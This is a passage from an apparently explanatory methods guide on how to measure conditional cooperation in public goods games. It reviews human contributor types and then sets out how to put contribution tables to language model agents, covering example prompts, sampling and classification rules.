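# Measuring Conditional Cooperation in Language Model Agents

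## The public goods game and the contributor types found in people

Conditional cooperation is the willingness to give more to a common cause when other people give more. Economists study it with the public goods game, in which each member of a small group decides how much of a private endowment to put into a shared pot. The pot grows, and every member receives an equal share of it, whether they gave or not. Many people roughly match what the others give, and some give nothing whatever the others do. A smaller number give more as the others give more, but only up to a point, after which they give less. Researchers can also use the game to study language model agents, which are programs in which a large language model makes decisions and acts on them, often alongside people or other agents. Economists designed the measurement for people, so the human results are the natural baseline for models'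 results.

### The game and its payoffs

In the standard version four players receive 20 tokens each. A player who puts g tokens in the pot earns

earnings = 20 − g + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

The first part, 20 − g, is what the player keeps. The second part is the player's share of the pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four members, so each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to every member, including the contributor. Economists call this 0.4 the marginal per-capita return.

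If nobody gives anything, each player ends with 20 tokens. If all four give everything, the pot holds 80 and each player earns 32. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the pot holds 60 and pays each player 24. The three givers end with 24, while the fourth also keeps the original 20 and ends with 44. If only one player gives everything, that player ends with 8 tokens, the worst result of all, and the other three end with 28 each.

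A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it and 0.4 to a player who puts it in the pot, so giving a token costs the giver 0.6. This loss is the same whether the others put in 60 tokens or none. Giving nothing is therefore the dominant choice, meaning it earns a player the most whatever the others do. But the token also pays 0.4 to each of the other three players, 1.2 in all, twice what the giver loses. In a group of four, any return between one quarter and one creates this conflict between a player's own earnings and the group's.

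People mostly do not make the dominant choice. Contributions are usually between 40% and 60% of the endowment, according to the literature reviewed in *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (Schäffer, Král and Kun, 2025).

### Preferences, beliefs and the strategy method

A single contribution is hard to interpret because it reflects both a preference (how the player wants to respond to others) and a belief (what she expects them to do). A player who gives 10 tokens may always give 10, or she may match the others and expect 10 from them. Similarly, a player who gives nothing may be willing to match a generous group but expect the others to give nothing. Asking players what they expect helps only in part. Beliefs and contributions are correlated, but a player who has already decided to keep her tokens may convince herself that everyone else will do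 the same.

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a way around this in 1967, for an experiment on competition between a few firms. In his strategy method, a player states a decision for every situation that could arise, before anyone knows which one will. In the public goods game, players say how much they would give if the others gave 0 on average, if the others gave 1, and so on. Because each question specifies what the others give, the player's beliefs about them can't affect the answer. The list of answers is the player's contribution schedule.

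An experiment by Gächter and Marino Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, shows why it is useful to measure preferences and expectations separately. They recruited 936 young adults in the United Kingdom online, collected a contribution schedule from each, and then had them play the ordinary game once and state what they expected of the others. In groups of three with 10 tokens each, doubling the return from 0.4 to 0.8 raised the average contribution from about 4.0 to 5.0 tokens. The mix of types hardly changed, but the average expectation rose from 4.0 to 4.6, and Gächter and Marino Fages attribute most of the rise in contributions to this added optimism. Without the schedules, the rise could be mistaken for a change in people's disposition to cooperate. Preferences did change slightly, since the average schedule entry also rose by about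 half a token where they used the original procedure for collecting schedules.

### The original experiment

That original procedure comes from *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001). The subjects were 44 first- and second-semester undergraduates at the University of Zurich, from any field except economics, who formed eleven groups of four. The payoffs were those given above. After reading the instructions, all the students correctly answered ten control questions about the game.

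Each student then made two decisions, with no time limit and without knowing what the others had chosen. The first was the unconditional contribution, a single number from 0 to 20. For the second, the student filled in a table with 21 rows, one for each average contribution the other three members could make, rounded to whole tokens, by entering how much she would give in each case.

Participants could fill in a hypothetical table generously at no cost to themselves, so the economists made both answers count toward real earnings. One participant threw a four-sided die to select one member of each group. The selected member's contribution came from her table, while the other three gave their unconditional contributions. For example, if those three contributions are 4, 6 and 8 tokens, their average is 6, and the selected member gives the amount in her table's row for 6. If that amount is 5,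 the pot holds 23 tokens and every member receives 9.2 from it. She ends with 24.2 tokens, and the member who gave 8 ends with 21.2. Nobody knew in advance whom the die would select or what the average would be, so any row could affect a participant's earnings. The students earned 27.6 Swiss francs on average, about 21 dollars at the time.

The participants played only once and knew it, so a rising schedule could not be an investment in reputation or an attempt to influence the others in later rounds. A player who cares only about her own earnings would enter zero in all 21 rows of the table.

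Thirteen of the 44 students were free riders, who entered zero in all 21 rows. They make up just under 30% of the sample, which the paper's abstract rounds to a third. Twenty-two students, exactly half, were conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose with the average of the others. Four of these 22 matched that average exactly in every row. Six students (14%) were hump-shaped contributors. On average, they roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave steadily less as the others gave more. Of the remaining three students, one gave a single token in every row, and the other two filled in tables with no clear pattern.

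The unconditional contributions, 6.7 tokens on average, fit these types fairly well. Conditional cooperators gave 8.4 and hump-shaped contributors 9.0. Free riders gave 2.0, which is low but above the zero their tables would suggest. Fischbacher and colleagues point out that a selfish player might give unconditionally in the hope that the fourth member's table will lead that member to give more in return. This hope is weak, because one more token from one of the other three members raises their average by only a third of a token. If the fourth member matches that rise exactly, the pot grows by 1.33 tokens and the giver gets back 0.53, still a loss. The giver gains only if the fourth member adds more than 4.5 tokens for each token by which the average rises, as might happen at a sudden jump in someone's table. Some of the free riders' 2.0 tokens probably reflect indecision, or generosity that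 had passed by the time they filled in the table.

### Shares in later samples

Forty-four students in one city are weak evidence for a typology, and many researchers have since repeated the experiment. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional Cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 people and classified all the schedules using one refined set of rules. As in the original experiment, conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent. People who gave the same substantial amount in every row were very rare. Li and Noussair (2023) summarize those figures in *Conditional cooperation and group size*. The share of conditional cooperators averages 61.7% across studies and ranges from 40.7% to 77.6%, while hump-shaped contributors make up about 10%.

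The Zurich sample thus had somewhat fewer conditional cooperators than usual. Schäffer and colleagues list the published shares for about fifty samples, which range even more widely, from 34% to 82% for conditional cooperators and from 0% to 36% for free riders. The table below gives a selection of samples, including Burlando and Guala's replication in *Conditional cooperation* with 92 people, most of them students in Trento.

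| Sample | People | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Hump-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich, the original experiment | 44 | 50% | 29.5% | 13.6% |
| United States, 2008 | 36 | 80.6% | 8.3% | not reported |
| Austria, 2008 | 36 | 44.4% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Japan, 2008 | 36 | 41.7% | 36.1% | 11.1% |
| Ethiopia, 2010 | 679 | 34.0% | 11.5% | 2.9% |
| Trento | 92 | 76.1% | 8.7% | 6.5% |
| United Kingdom, online, 2021 | 936 | 80.9% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
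| Arizona, groups of four | 66 | 48.5% | 18.2% | 13.6% |
| Hungary, online, 2023–24 | 265 | 80.4% | 6.8% | 0.7% |

Part of this spread is noise, since a share of 42% in a sample of 36 people has a margin of error of about 16 points. But the three 2008 samples come from a single study, and the 39-point gap between its American and Japanese participants is too large for chance alone. Procedures also differ. The Hungarian respondents answered an unpaid questionnaire, the return was 0.5 for the players in Trento and Hungary but 0.7 for those in Arizona, and researchers have not all used the same rules to assign schedules to types. A new result therefore has to be compared with a range of human distributions, in which conditional cooperators are usually the largest group.

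The evidence is mixed on whether people keep the same type across situations. Li and Noussair had 66 people fill in tables for groups of two, four and eight, and two thirds of them kept the same type throughout. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) found less stability in the sequential prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which the second player states in advance how to answer cooperation and how to answer defection. Each participant played eight versions with different payoffs. The share of conditional cooperators ranged from 27% to 48% across versions, and more than 70% of people changed their strategy at least once. They returned cooperation more often when defecting would have gained them little or cost the other player a lot.

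Baader and colleagues conclude that a type assigned in one game should not be applied to another game with different payoffs. Types appear more stable in public goods games, but this does not really contradict their conclusion. In the prisoner's dilemma, people can only cooperate or defect, so a modest change in payoffs can reverse a person's whole strategy. In a contribution table with 21 rows, the same change might only slightly alter the slope of a person's responses and leave their type unchanged. Comparisons of average shares can also hide individuals who switch in opposite directions. It is safest to read a type as a description of how someone responds in a particular game at particular stakes.

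### Giving a little less than the others

Most conditional cooperators do not match the others in full. In the Zurich tables, only 11.9% of entries by conditional cooperators were above the contribution of the others, and most of those who departed from exact matching did so in their own favour. Fischbacher and colleagues call this conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias. A convenient measure of the response is its slope, the number of additional tokens a player gives when the average of the others rises by one. Exact matching has a slope of 1. Among the participants in Arizona who were conditional cooperators at every group size, the average slope was 0.76 in pairs, 0.78 in groups of four and 0.80 in groups of eight. When the average contribution of the others rises from 5 tokens to 15, such a player gives about 8 more.

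The slope of a schedule is different from its level. Someone who always gives two tokens less than the others has a slope of 1 over most of the table but never contributes her full share. Someone who gives half as much as the others has a slope of 0.5, and the gap widens as the others give more. An average slope of 0.78 can come from a group that includes both types as well as people who match the others exactly.

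Schäffer and colleagues object to calling people "cooperators" when they consistently give less than the others, and propose the term "conditional free riders" instead. By the standard rules, 80% of the respondents in their Hungarian survey were conditional cooperators. When the researchers sorted the schedules again, 43% of the sample matched the others exactly, 17% always gave at least as much as the others and sometimes more, and 14% never gave more than the others and sometimes gave less. The survey involved no money, and only 54% of the respondents correctly answered the harder of its two comprehension questions, so the large share of exact matchers may partly reflect how easy it is to be fair when no money is at stake. Still, the objection is sound, because "conditional cooperator" usually describes the direction in which a player responds to others, not how generous the response is.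 The difference matters when group members react to one another, because small shortfalls can add up. This is one proposed reason why contributions tend to fall over repeated rounds.

### The hump shape

Hump-shaped contributors give more as others give more, up to the halfway mark, and then give less. This pattern is harder to explain than matching others or keeping everything. Burlando and Guala called it puzzling when it appeared in Trento, and it has since been found in laboratories in several countries and among users of common forests in Ethiopia. Many researchers have treated it as noise or included it in another category. Misunderstanding is one possible explanation. Both hump-shaped respondents in the Hungarian survey got at least one comprehension question wrong, but two people are too few to support a conclusion.

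Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026) give a different account in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*. They write that nobody had previously offered a rationale for the pattern comparable to the one for conditional cooperation. They used an evolutionary simulation to find the conditions under which a hump-shaped strategy would succeed. Contributions are fractions of the endowment, and each player follows one of four fixed rules: give everything, give nothing, match the average of the others, or match that average up to one half and give one minus the average when it is higher. The players meet in groups and adjust to each other until their contributions settle. Strategies that earn more leave more copies in the next generation, and the simulation runs for 50,000 generations.

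In the simulation, unlike the laboratory game, the pot does not have to pay in proportion to its contents. It can pay almost nothing until the group's average contribution nears one half and almost the full amount beyond that, much as a collective hunt fails with too few hunters and gains little from extra ones. When this jump was fairly steep, matchers made up about 96% of the population in groups of four. In groups of twelve, the hump-shaped strategy was the most common at about 56%, and about 23% gave everything. In groups of sixteen, those who gave nothing were the most common type, and cooperation fell to about 5%.

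The success in groups of twelve depends on how a single full contributor changes what hump-shaped players give. In the limiting case, the pot pays nothing if the average contribution is one half or less and the full amount if it is higher. Twelve hump-shaped players who start out expecting 0.56 from one another settle at 0.44 each, so they miss the threshold and each keeps only 0.56 of an endowment of 1. If a player who gives everything replaces one of them, the other eleven settle at 10/21, or about 0.48, and the group average rises to 0.52, just above the threshold. The pot then pays everyone 4.8. The full contributor ends with 4.8, compared with 0.56 for each player in the group that failed, and the hump-shaped players end with about 5.3. Full contributors can therefore spread when they are rare, but once they are common, hump-shaped players earn more, and the two types coexist. Neither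 pure free riders nor matchers can spread in this mixture.

This is at best a suggestive explanation of what people do in the laboratory. The Zurich game has four players, one round and a pot that pays in strict proportion to contributions, and in groups of four the simulation favours matchers. The explanation therefore requires people to carry a habit from larger groups with thresholds into a setting where it does not fit. The mixture also depends on a sizeable minority of full contributors, but they made up only 1.5% of the Hungarian respondents and 2% of the players in Trento. And the strategy succeeds only if its turning point lies at or above the threshold of the pot. Otsubo and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet checked whether hump-shaped contributors adjust their turning point in this way. Their model does establish that the pattern can be a workable strategy, which is reason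 enough to keep it as a separate type rather than discard it as error.

### Why profile a language model agent

Agents built on language models increasingly share resources and chores, such as a budget of computing time or the work of checking each other's output, and each agent can leave the contributing to the others. People who combine such agents want to know how they will behave when their partners change. This can't be seen from an agent's average contribution, but it can be seen from its contribution schedule, even before it meets a partner. Suppose two agents each contribute 10 tokens when they know nothing about the others. One gives 10 in every row of the table, while the other matches its partners exactly and gave 10 because it expected them to do the same. The first will still give 10 whether its new partners give 2 or 18, while the second will give 2 or 18 to match them.

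Another reason, which has no close parallel in people, is that a group of agents may consist of copies of one model. A human group is nearly always a mixture of types, so a few free riders or generous members can lower or raise the group's contributions. Four copies with a free rider's schedule always earn 20 tokens each, while four copies that exactly match the others' contributions can earn anything from 20 to 32 each, depending only on what they expect of one another at the start.

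## Putting the contribution table to a language model

A contribution table consists of text and numbers, so a researcher can give it to a language model much as Fischbacher and colleagues gave it to students in Zurich. A student fills in the table once, while a model can answer the same question hundreds of times, each time in a new conversation without its earlier answers. Unlike the students, the model is not paid, and its answers depend on settings such as the amount of randomness in the choice of each word. The researcher therefore has more to decide than the economists in Zurich did, and should decide most of it before collecting any answers.

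### The game and the other players

Groups of four, 20 tokens and a return of 0.4 are the natural starting point, because most human schedules come from groups of three or four with returns of 0.4 or 0.5. But many published papers describe this version, so a model may reproduce the published pattern. Unusual numbers, such as five players, 12 tokens and a return of 0.35, make this less likely.

Such a change probably makes the results only slightly less comparable with those from people. In a second experiment by Gächter and Marino Fages, 1,200 people filled in tables for groups of 3 or 30, with returns between 0.04 and 0.8, and the share of each type stayed similar. However, in one comparison, where a token produced only 1.2 tokens for the whole group, the share of free riders rose from 2% in small groups to 6.7% in large ones.

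A smaller endowment of 10 tokens shortens the table from 21 rows to 11, which nearly halves the number of conversations if each row needs its own. But a player who wants to give half as much as the others has to round in every second row. The sequential prisoner's dilemma is shorter still, with one opening move and two replies, but two replies are too few to show a slope or a hump.

The rows are ambiguous. An average of 10 can come from three members who give 10 each, or from members who give 0, 10 and 20, and a player might respond differently to the two cases. A researcher can remove the ambiguity by writing that each of the others gives 10, but this departs from the standard wording.

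The rules should avoid words that suggest an answer, such as "cooperate", "fair" or "free ride". The Zurich instructions called the pot a "project". Worked examples help weaker models with the arithmetic, but the numbers in an example can also steer the answer. The rules should therefore include either several examples with very different contributions or no examples.

The prompt should also identify the other players as people, copies of the same model or other models, since the model will otherwise make an assumption that the researcher cannot see. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) also disclosed the rule that each scripted partner followed, which removes any uncertainty about the partner but leaves the researcher unable to measure what the model expects the partner to do.

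Four copies with the same instructions will tend to answer alike, so a model could treat its own choice as a choice for the whole group and contribute because 32 tokens each is better than 20. That reasoning applies to the unconditional contribution but not to the table, where each row fixes what the others give and the giver still loses 0.6 of each token contributed. If replacing "people" with "copies" changes the table as well, the model is responding to who the others are, and not only to what they give.

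### The unconditional contribution and the belief

Researchers have asked their questions in different orders. Participants in Zurich gave their unconditional contribution first, while Gächter and Marino Fages began with the table. Columbus and Böhm (2021), in *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, asked for the belief, then the decision, then the table.

Order matters more for a model, because its earlier answers become part of the text it continues. A model that has just written that it gives 10 may write that it expects others to give 10, simply because the two answers match. Asking each question in a fresh conversation prevents this, but then the researcher cannot pair beliefs with contributions to check whether the two rise together. A reasonable compromise is to ask for the contribution and the belief in one conversation, reversing the order in half of the draws, and to keep the table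 in a separate conversation.

The belief can be a single number or a range. Columbus and Böhm asked people for the lowest and highest amounts they expected from a partner who could transfer up to 10 euros. They paid a bonus if the true amount fell inside the range, and the bonus shrank as the range widened. The midpoints averaged 4.5 euros and the widths 5.4 euros, so a single number would have hidden much of people's uncertainty. A model earns no bonus, so nothing discourages it from giving a needlessly wide range. Sampling a single number many times is no substitute for asking for a range, because the variation between answers may differ from the model's uncertainty within each one.

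### One reply or separate rows

The researcher can ask for all the rows in one reply, as in the Zurich experiment, or ask about each row in a fresh conversation. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave Qwen models one average contribution at a time, using an eleven-point grid with twenty repetitions.

Asking for the whole table in one reply takes little compute and gives a complete schedule in each draw. But the model writes the rows in order, with the earlier ones in its context. Once it has written 0, 1, 2 and 3, it is likely to write 4 next, whatever it would have answered if asked about 4 alone. One reply therefore favours tidy patterns, such as exact matching or a constant amount, and may hide irregular ones. People can also see their earlier entries, so this method is closer to the human procedure than asking about each row separately.

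Asking for each row separately prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones, but it also means that no single draw contains a complete schedule. Suppose a model contributes nothing in any row in half of its draws, as a free rider would, and matches the others' contribution exactly in the other half. With whole tables, the researcher sees two types. With separate rows, half the answers in the row for 20 are 0 and half are 20, and the average response has a slope of 0.5. A model that chose at random between nothing and full matching in every row would produce the same data. Researchers can therefore use separate rows to measure the average response and the spread in each row, but not to identify the types of individual draws.

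A third option is to ask about the rows one by one within a single conversation. This allows any order of rows and still yields a full schedule, but the model can again see its earlier answers when it gives each new one. If the budget allows, researchers should use both whole tables and separate rows. If the average curves agree, the format matters little for that model. If they disagree, researchers should report two profiles rather than average them.

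### How far tables and direct answers agree in people

Presenting each row separately resembles the direct-response method, in which a player learns what the others did and then responds once. In the strategy method, a player instead plans responses to many imagined situations, and economists have long worried that such a plan is too detached to show how people respond to a real one. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) collected 29 comparisons between the two methods. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference and nine gave mixed results.

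All five studies with evidence on punishment or rejection found more of it under direct response. In one of them, when players responded to their partner's actual choice, 56% punished a partner who had misled them, but only 28% did so when they had to commit in advance. The number of situations also seemed to matter. Four of the 13 comparisons with at most two conditional choices found a clear difference, while none of the 16 with three or more did, although six of those had mixed results. A contribution table has many rows and no punishment, so it is among the safer uses of the method.

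One of the 29 comparisons used a public goods game. People in groups of four played ten rounds in which they filled in a contribution table and ten in which they contributed directly. Average contributions were almost identical under the two methods, and most individuals stayed within two tokens of their stated plan in at least seven rounds. *The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia, 2012) also tested the same people with both methods. Those whose tables classified them as conditional cooperators also cooperated conditionally when they contributed directly, and free riders gave less than everyone else.

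Later experiments with other games had mostly similar results. Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025), in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, had groups of five decide in sequence whether to cooperate, and found no significant difference in cooperation between the strategy and direct-response methods. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) reports an online experiment with more than 8,000 people. Stating a reply to every possible move did not change how often participants rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers. But it made them less likely to reward defection or reject fair offers, which the paper interprets as a reduction in mistakes.

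Columbus and Böhm found a larger gap. In their two-player game, 1,088 people in Germany decided how much of 10 euros to transfer to a partner, who received double the amount. When both players decided at the same time, the average transfer was 5.94 euros. Their tables predicted an average of only 4.72 euros, given what each person expected the partner to transfer. Free riders showed no gap, while conditional cooperators who expected little from their partner transferred much more than their tables implied. A second study suggested a reason. People considered giving half the most appropriate choice when both players decided at the same time, but matching the partner's transfer more appropriate when they faced a table.

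This does not contradict the survey by Brandts and Charness. Most of the studies they surveyed compared a plan with a response to a known move, while Columbus and Böhm compared it with a decision made without knowing the partner's move. Everyone in the Columbus and Böhm study also filled in the table last, so order may explain part of the gap. Still, a table that lists the others' contributions row by row may well encourage people to match them. A model trained on human writing could react to the same cue, although that is an inference from people. People give more unconditionally than their tables imply at their stated beliefs, so the same gap in a model does not by itself show that the table is invalid.

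The tables of Gächter and Marino Fages also suggest that a contribution table captures much, but not all, of how people respond to others. Gächter and Marino Fages used each person's table and her stated belief about what the others would give to predict her contribution, then compared the prediction with what she gave. The most common error was zero, and table and belief together explained between 42% and 55% of the variation in contributions. But among people whose tables predicted the same amount, those who expected one token more from the others gave between 0.2 and 0.4 tokens more.

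Chen and Schonger (2023) point out in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II* that, in theory, the strategy method and direct response are equivalent for players who care only about money but need not be for players who care about other things. A player might, for instance, want a plan that looks decent even in situations that never arise.

### Row order and labels

A table that runs from 0 to 20 can lead the model to count upwards, so the researcher can reverse the rows in some draws and shuffle them in others. Shuffling breaks up the sequence, but it makes the task harder, and a weak model may lose track of which row it is answering. The reply format should therefore repeat the others' average beside each answer.

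The researcher should vary the labels in the same way. Half of the prompts can ask how many tokens the model puts in and half how many it keeps, and the researcher can then convert the amounts kept into contributions. Some prompts can also call the "project" a "shared account". Abels and colleagues cite several studies in which models' choices changed with the order of the options, the elicitation protocol or the presentation of the task, so using a single layout is risky even if its wording seems neutral. The researcher should use each layout equally often and record it with each answer, because averaging over layouts can hide opposite effects.

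### Temperature, reasoning and the system prompt

Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. Near zero, the model gives almost the same reply every time, which is convenient but hides how likely the other answers were. A higher temperature shows more of the range of answers but also produces more mistakes. For predicting an agent's behaviour, the best temperature is the one the agent will use in practice. For a general description of the model, testing two or three temperatures is better than testing one.

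Teo varied the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.3 in Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. Higher temperatures spread first-round contributions more widely around a single peak, but did not produce the separate groups found among people. A researcher who wants a varied group of artificial players therefore has to vary the models or the prompts.

Reasoning effort, which sets how long a reasoning model works on a problem before answering, can change its answer. A model that reasons for longer is more likely to work out that giving nothing earns the most. If the model offers several effort levels, it is worth running a low and a high one and treating them as separate profiles. The researcher may be unable to adjust a reasoning model's temperature, and should then record the provider's default.

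The system prompt is the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request. Leaving it empty comes closest to a neutral baseline. But an agent built to negotiate for a company should fill in the table under its actual instructions, because it will have the same instructions when it interacts with its partners.

For a model that runs on the researcher's own hardware, the record also needs to include the number of bits used to store each weight, which operators often reduce to save memory. Across Teo's models, the choice between four and eight bits made no systematic difference. But in a guessing game where people average about 37, one small model averaged about 1 with four bits and 44.5 with eight.

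### The number of draws

The right number of draws depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. For the slope from separate rows, with s as the typical spread of answers within a row, in tokens, and n draws per row, the standard error is

standard error = s / √(n × sum of squared distances of the rows from their mean)

The sum is 770 for all 21 rows and 440 for the eleven even-numbered ones. If answers within a row typically vary by 4 tokens, 20 draws per row give a standard error of 0.03 with 21 rows and 0.04 with eleven. The 21-row design takes 420 conversations. Eleven rows with 35 draws each give the same precision with 385 conversations, but a sudden jump between the tested rows could go unnoticed. When the model fills in a whole table in one reply, the formula underestimates the standard error because the rows depend on one another. In that case, the researcher should calculate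 a slope for each table and estimate the standard error from the spread of those slopes.

Estimating the share of each type takes many more draws. If half of a model's tables are those of conditional cooperators, the margin of error on that share is about 22 percentage points with 20 tables and about 10 with 100. A type that appears in 5% of draws has a 64% chance of showing up at least once in 20 tables, and it takes 59 tables to raise that chance to 95%. More draws give a more precise description of the same model under the same prompt, but even a thousand cannot support a claim about models in general.

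### Refusals and invalid answers

Some replies will contain no usable number. A model may refuse to play, explain that its choice would depend on the circumstances, skip a row, contribute 25 tokens when it has only 20, or reach the length limit before answering. The researcher should set a rule for each case in advance. A simple rule is to repeat the same prompt in a new conversation up to three times, keep the first valid reply and store every failure.

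Correcting invalid replies without reporting it can assign a model a type that it never showed. Counting refusals as zero makes them look like free riding, and reducing a reply of 25 to the maximum of 20 makes it look like full contribution. Dropping invalid replies is harmless only if they are equally common in all rows. If a model refuses mainly when the others give nothing, the remaining answers are little evidence of how it treats free riders, so the results should include the failure rate for each row.

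Many providers can force a reply into a fixed format, with a whole number from 0 to 20 in every field. This prevents most invalid answers, but it also makes misunderstandings harder to detect, because a model that has misunderstood the game will still fill in the fields. A small batch of unrestricted replies is a useful check before the main run.

### What remains of the incentives

The die in Zurich meant that any row could affect real earnings, but people's tables seem to depend only weakly on that incentive. Gächter and Marino Fages compared groups of 30, where a table has a one-in-thirty chance of counting, with a procedure that made the table count half of the time, and found much the same distribution of types. The Zurich students also filled in a second, hypothetical table afterwards, and it was almost identical to the first. This is weaker evidence, since they may have remembered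 their earlier answers.

A model cannot exchange the tokens for anything, so its answers show how it responds to a description of the incentives. A researcher can test whether the answers depend on the payoffs at all by changing the return on contributions. Promising money that nobody will pay would not make up for the lack of real incentives. Brandts and Charness note that experimental economics rules out deception, and a model may also recognise the promise as empty and treat the whole task as fiction.

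The die also let each student take two roles. A model can do this without a die, giving unconditionally in one conversation and responding to the others in another, with its role certain each time. The die is worth keeping only if both questions are in the same conversation, or if the aim is to copy the human instructions closely.

The researcher can still partly play out the described game by grouping three unconditional contributions with one table, each from a different draw, and calculating the earnings. This is easy when the other players are copies of the model. If the prompt describes them as people, the three contributions have to come from people, for instance from an earlier experiment.

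The table also has to stay conditional for the prompts to be truthful. Brandts and Charness describe a game in which only 5 of 66 first movers made the choice that gave the second mover a decision. A purely direct method, which asks only second movers who actually face the decision, would have yielded 5 responses instead of 66. Copies of one model may vary even less, in which case most rows would never occur in actual play. A prompt for a single row can stay truthful by asking what the model would do if the average were 6.

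### An example prompt

The following rules open every conversation. The description of the other members is the part to change when they are not copies.

> You are one of four members of a group. The other three are copies of the same language model as you. Each member receives 20 tokens, decides how many to put into a project, in whole numbers from 0 to 20, and keeps the rest. For every token a member puts in, the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. Your earnings are 20, minus the tokens you put in, plus 0.4 times the total that all four members put in. The group plays once. After all members have answered, a program works out everyone's earnings. The tokens have no value outside this game.

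For the unconditional contribution and the belief, the prompt continues as follows, with the two questions in reverse order in half of the draws.

> You decide without knowing what the other three members put in. How many tokens do you put into the project? How many tokens do you expect the other three members to put in on average? End your reply with two lines: "Contribution:" followed by a whole number from 0 to 20, and "Expected average:" followed by a number from 0 to 20.

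For the whole table, a different conversation continues with this text and a new row order in each draw.

> The other three members have already decided, and you decide last. Before you learn their average contribution, rounded to a whole number, state how many tokens you put in for each possible average. The entry that matches their actual average will be your contribution. The possible averages are 7, 18, 0, 13, 4, 20, 9, 2, 15, 11, 6, 17, 1, 12, 19, 5, 10, 3, 16, 8 and 14. End your reply with one line for each average, in this order. On each line, write the others' average, a colon, and the whole number of tokens from 0 to 20 that you put in.

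For a separate row, the second part is shorter.

> The other three members have already decided. You decide last. If their average, rounded to a whole number, is 6 tokens, how many tokens do you put in? End your reply with one line: "Contribution:" followed by a whole number from 0 to 20.

### What to record

Another researcher should be able to repeat the measurement from the record alone. It should contain:

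- the exact version of the model, its provider, the dates of the calls and, for a model on local hardware, the number of bits per weight
- the temperature, the reasoning effort, the limit on the length of replies and any forced reply format
- the system prompt and the full text of every other prompt, with the row order and labels of each draw
- the group size, the endowment, the return and the description of the other players
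- which questions shared a conversation, and in what order
- the planned and actual number of draws, for each row if the rows were separate
- every reply in its original form, including any visible reasoning, alongside the numbers taken from it
- every refusal, invalid answer and retry, with its row and the rule for handling it
- whether a program really combined the draws into groups and worked out the earnings

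## Turning answers into types

A completed contribution table is a list of 11 or 21 numbers, and a researcher needs a rule to assign it to a type. Economists have written several such rules, which agree on the clearest cases but differ on many others. They designed these rules for people who fill in the table once, whereas a model can fill it in a hundred times.

### Rules based on correlation

Fischbacher and colleagues sorted the Zurich tables into four groups. A free rider enters zero in all 21 rows. A conditional cooperator's entries rise with the others' average, and 16 of the 22 conditional cooperators had tables that rose without falling. For tables with slight dips, the economists used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely the entries' ranking by size follows the order of the rows. The correlation had to be positive and significant at the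 1% level, meaning that entries in random order would produce one that strong less than 1% of the time. The economists identified hump-shaped contributors by eye and put everyone else under "other patterns", including the student who gave one token in every row.

Later researchers turned this into a rule that a program can apply. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* uses a common version, which accepts either a significant rank correlation or a table that never falls. The rules for the hump are more complicated. Schäffer and colleagues report that Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia required significant rank correlations for both the rise and the fall. *No association between genetic variants in MAOA, OXTR, and AVPR1a* uses a program that tries splitting each table after every entry from the third to the eighteenth, and looks for a split with a positive correlation before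 it and a negative one after it.

When Thöni and Volk collected their 17 replications, they found that researchers had not always used the same criteria, and they wrote a refined rule to settle the ambiguous cases. It uses Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the entries follow a straight line, and replaces the significance test with a fixed threshold. Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, state it for a table with eleven rows:

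- A free rider enters zero in every row.
- An unconditional cooperator enters the same positive amount in every row.
- A conditional cooperator's entries never fall and rise at least once, or their correlation with the others' average is at least 0.5.
- A hump-shaped contributor's entries rise to a turning point without falling and then fall without rising. Alternatively, the correlation is at least 0.5 up to the turning point and −0.5 or lower from there on.
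- A table that fits both of the last two descriptions belongs to a conditional cooperator only if the entry in the last row, where the others give the most, is above the table's average entry.
- Any remaining table is "other".

### Slopes and clusters

A researcher can also skip the types and fit a straight line to each table. With x for the others' average and y for the entry in that row, the line has

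slope = sum of (x − mean x)(y − mean y) / sum of (x − mean x)²

intercept = mean y − slope × mean x

The intercept estimates what the player gives when the others give nothing. *The determinants of trust*, a study of people in six countries, measures conditional cooperation by the slope alone. But Bartosch and Mischkowski (2023) point out in *The Importance of Reciprocity* that a slope near zero fits both a free rider and an unconditional cooperator. The intercept is needed to tell them apart. *Cooperation in the face of disaster* uses the line to classify players into types. A player is a free rider if the whole line lies below half the endowment, and an unconditional cooperator if it all lies above half. The study fits its lines to rounds of play, but the same cut-offs work for lines fitted to a table.

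Hierarchical clustering starts with each table as its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until only a few remain. The researcher chooses how many to keep and names them by looking at their typical members. The economists Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy used this method to regroup tables from several earlier experiments. They found two groups of conditional cooperators. Strong conditional cooperators matched the others at or near one for one, while weak conditional cooperators gave more as the others gave more, but at a much lower rate. The other clusters were "own maximisers", who gave nothing or very little, "unconditional high contributors", who gave nearly everything in every row, and a mixed remainder.

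### Four schedules compared

Four invented schedules show how the measures work. Each has eleven rows, one for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 in steps of 2. The first player gives exactly the others' average, the second gives nothing, the third always gives 10, and the fourth gives 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0.

| Schedule | Average entry | Slope | Intercept | Correlation | 2001 rule | Thöni and Volk's rule |
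|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | conditional cooperator | conditional cooperator |
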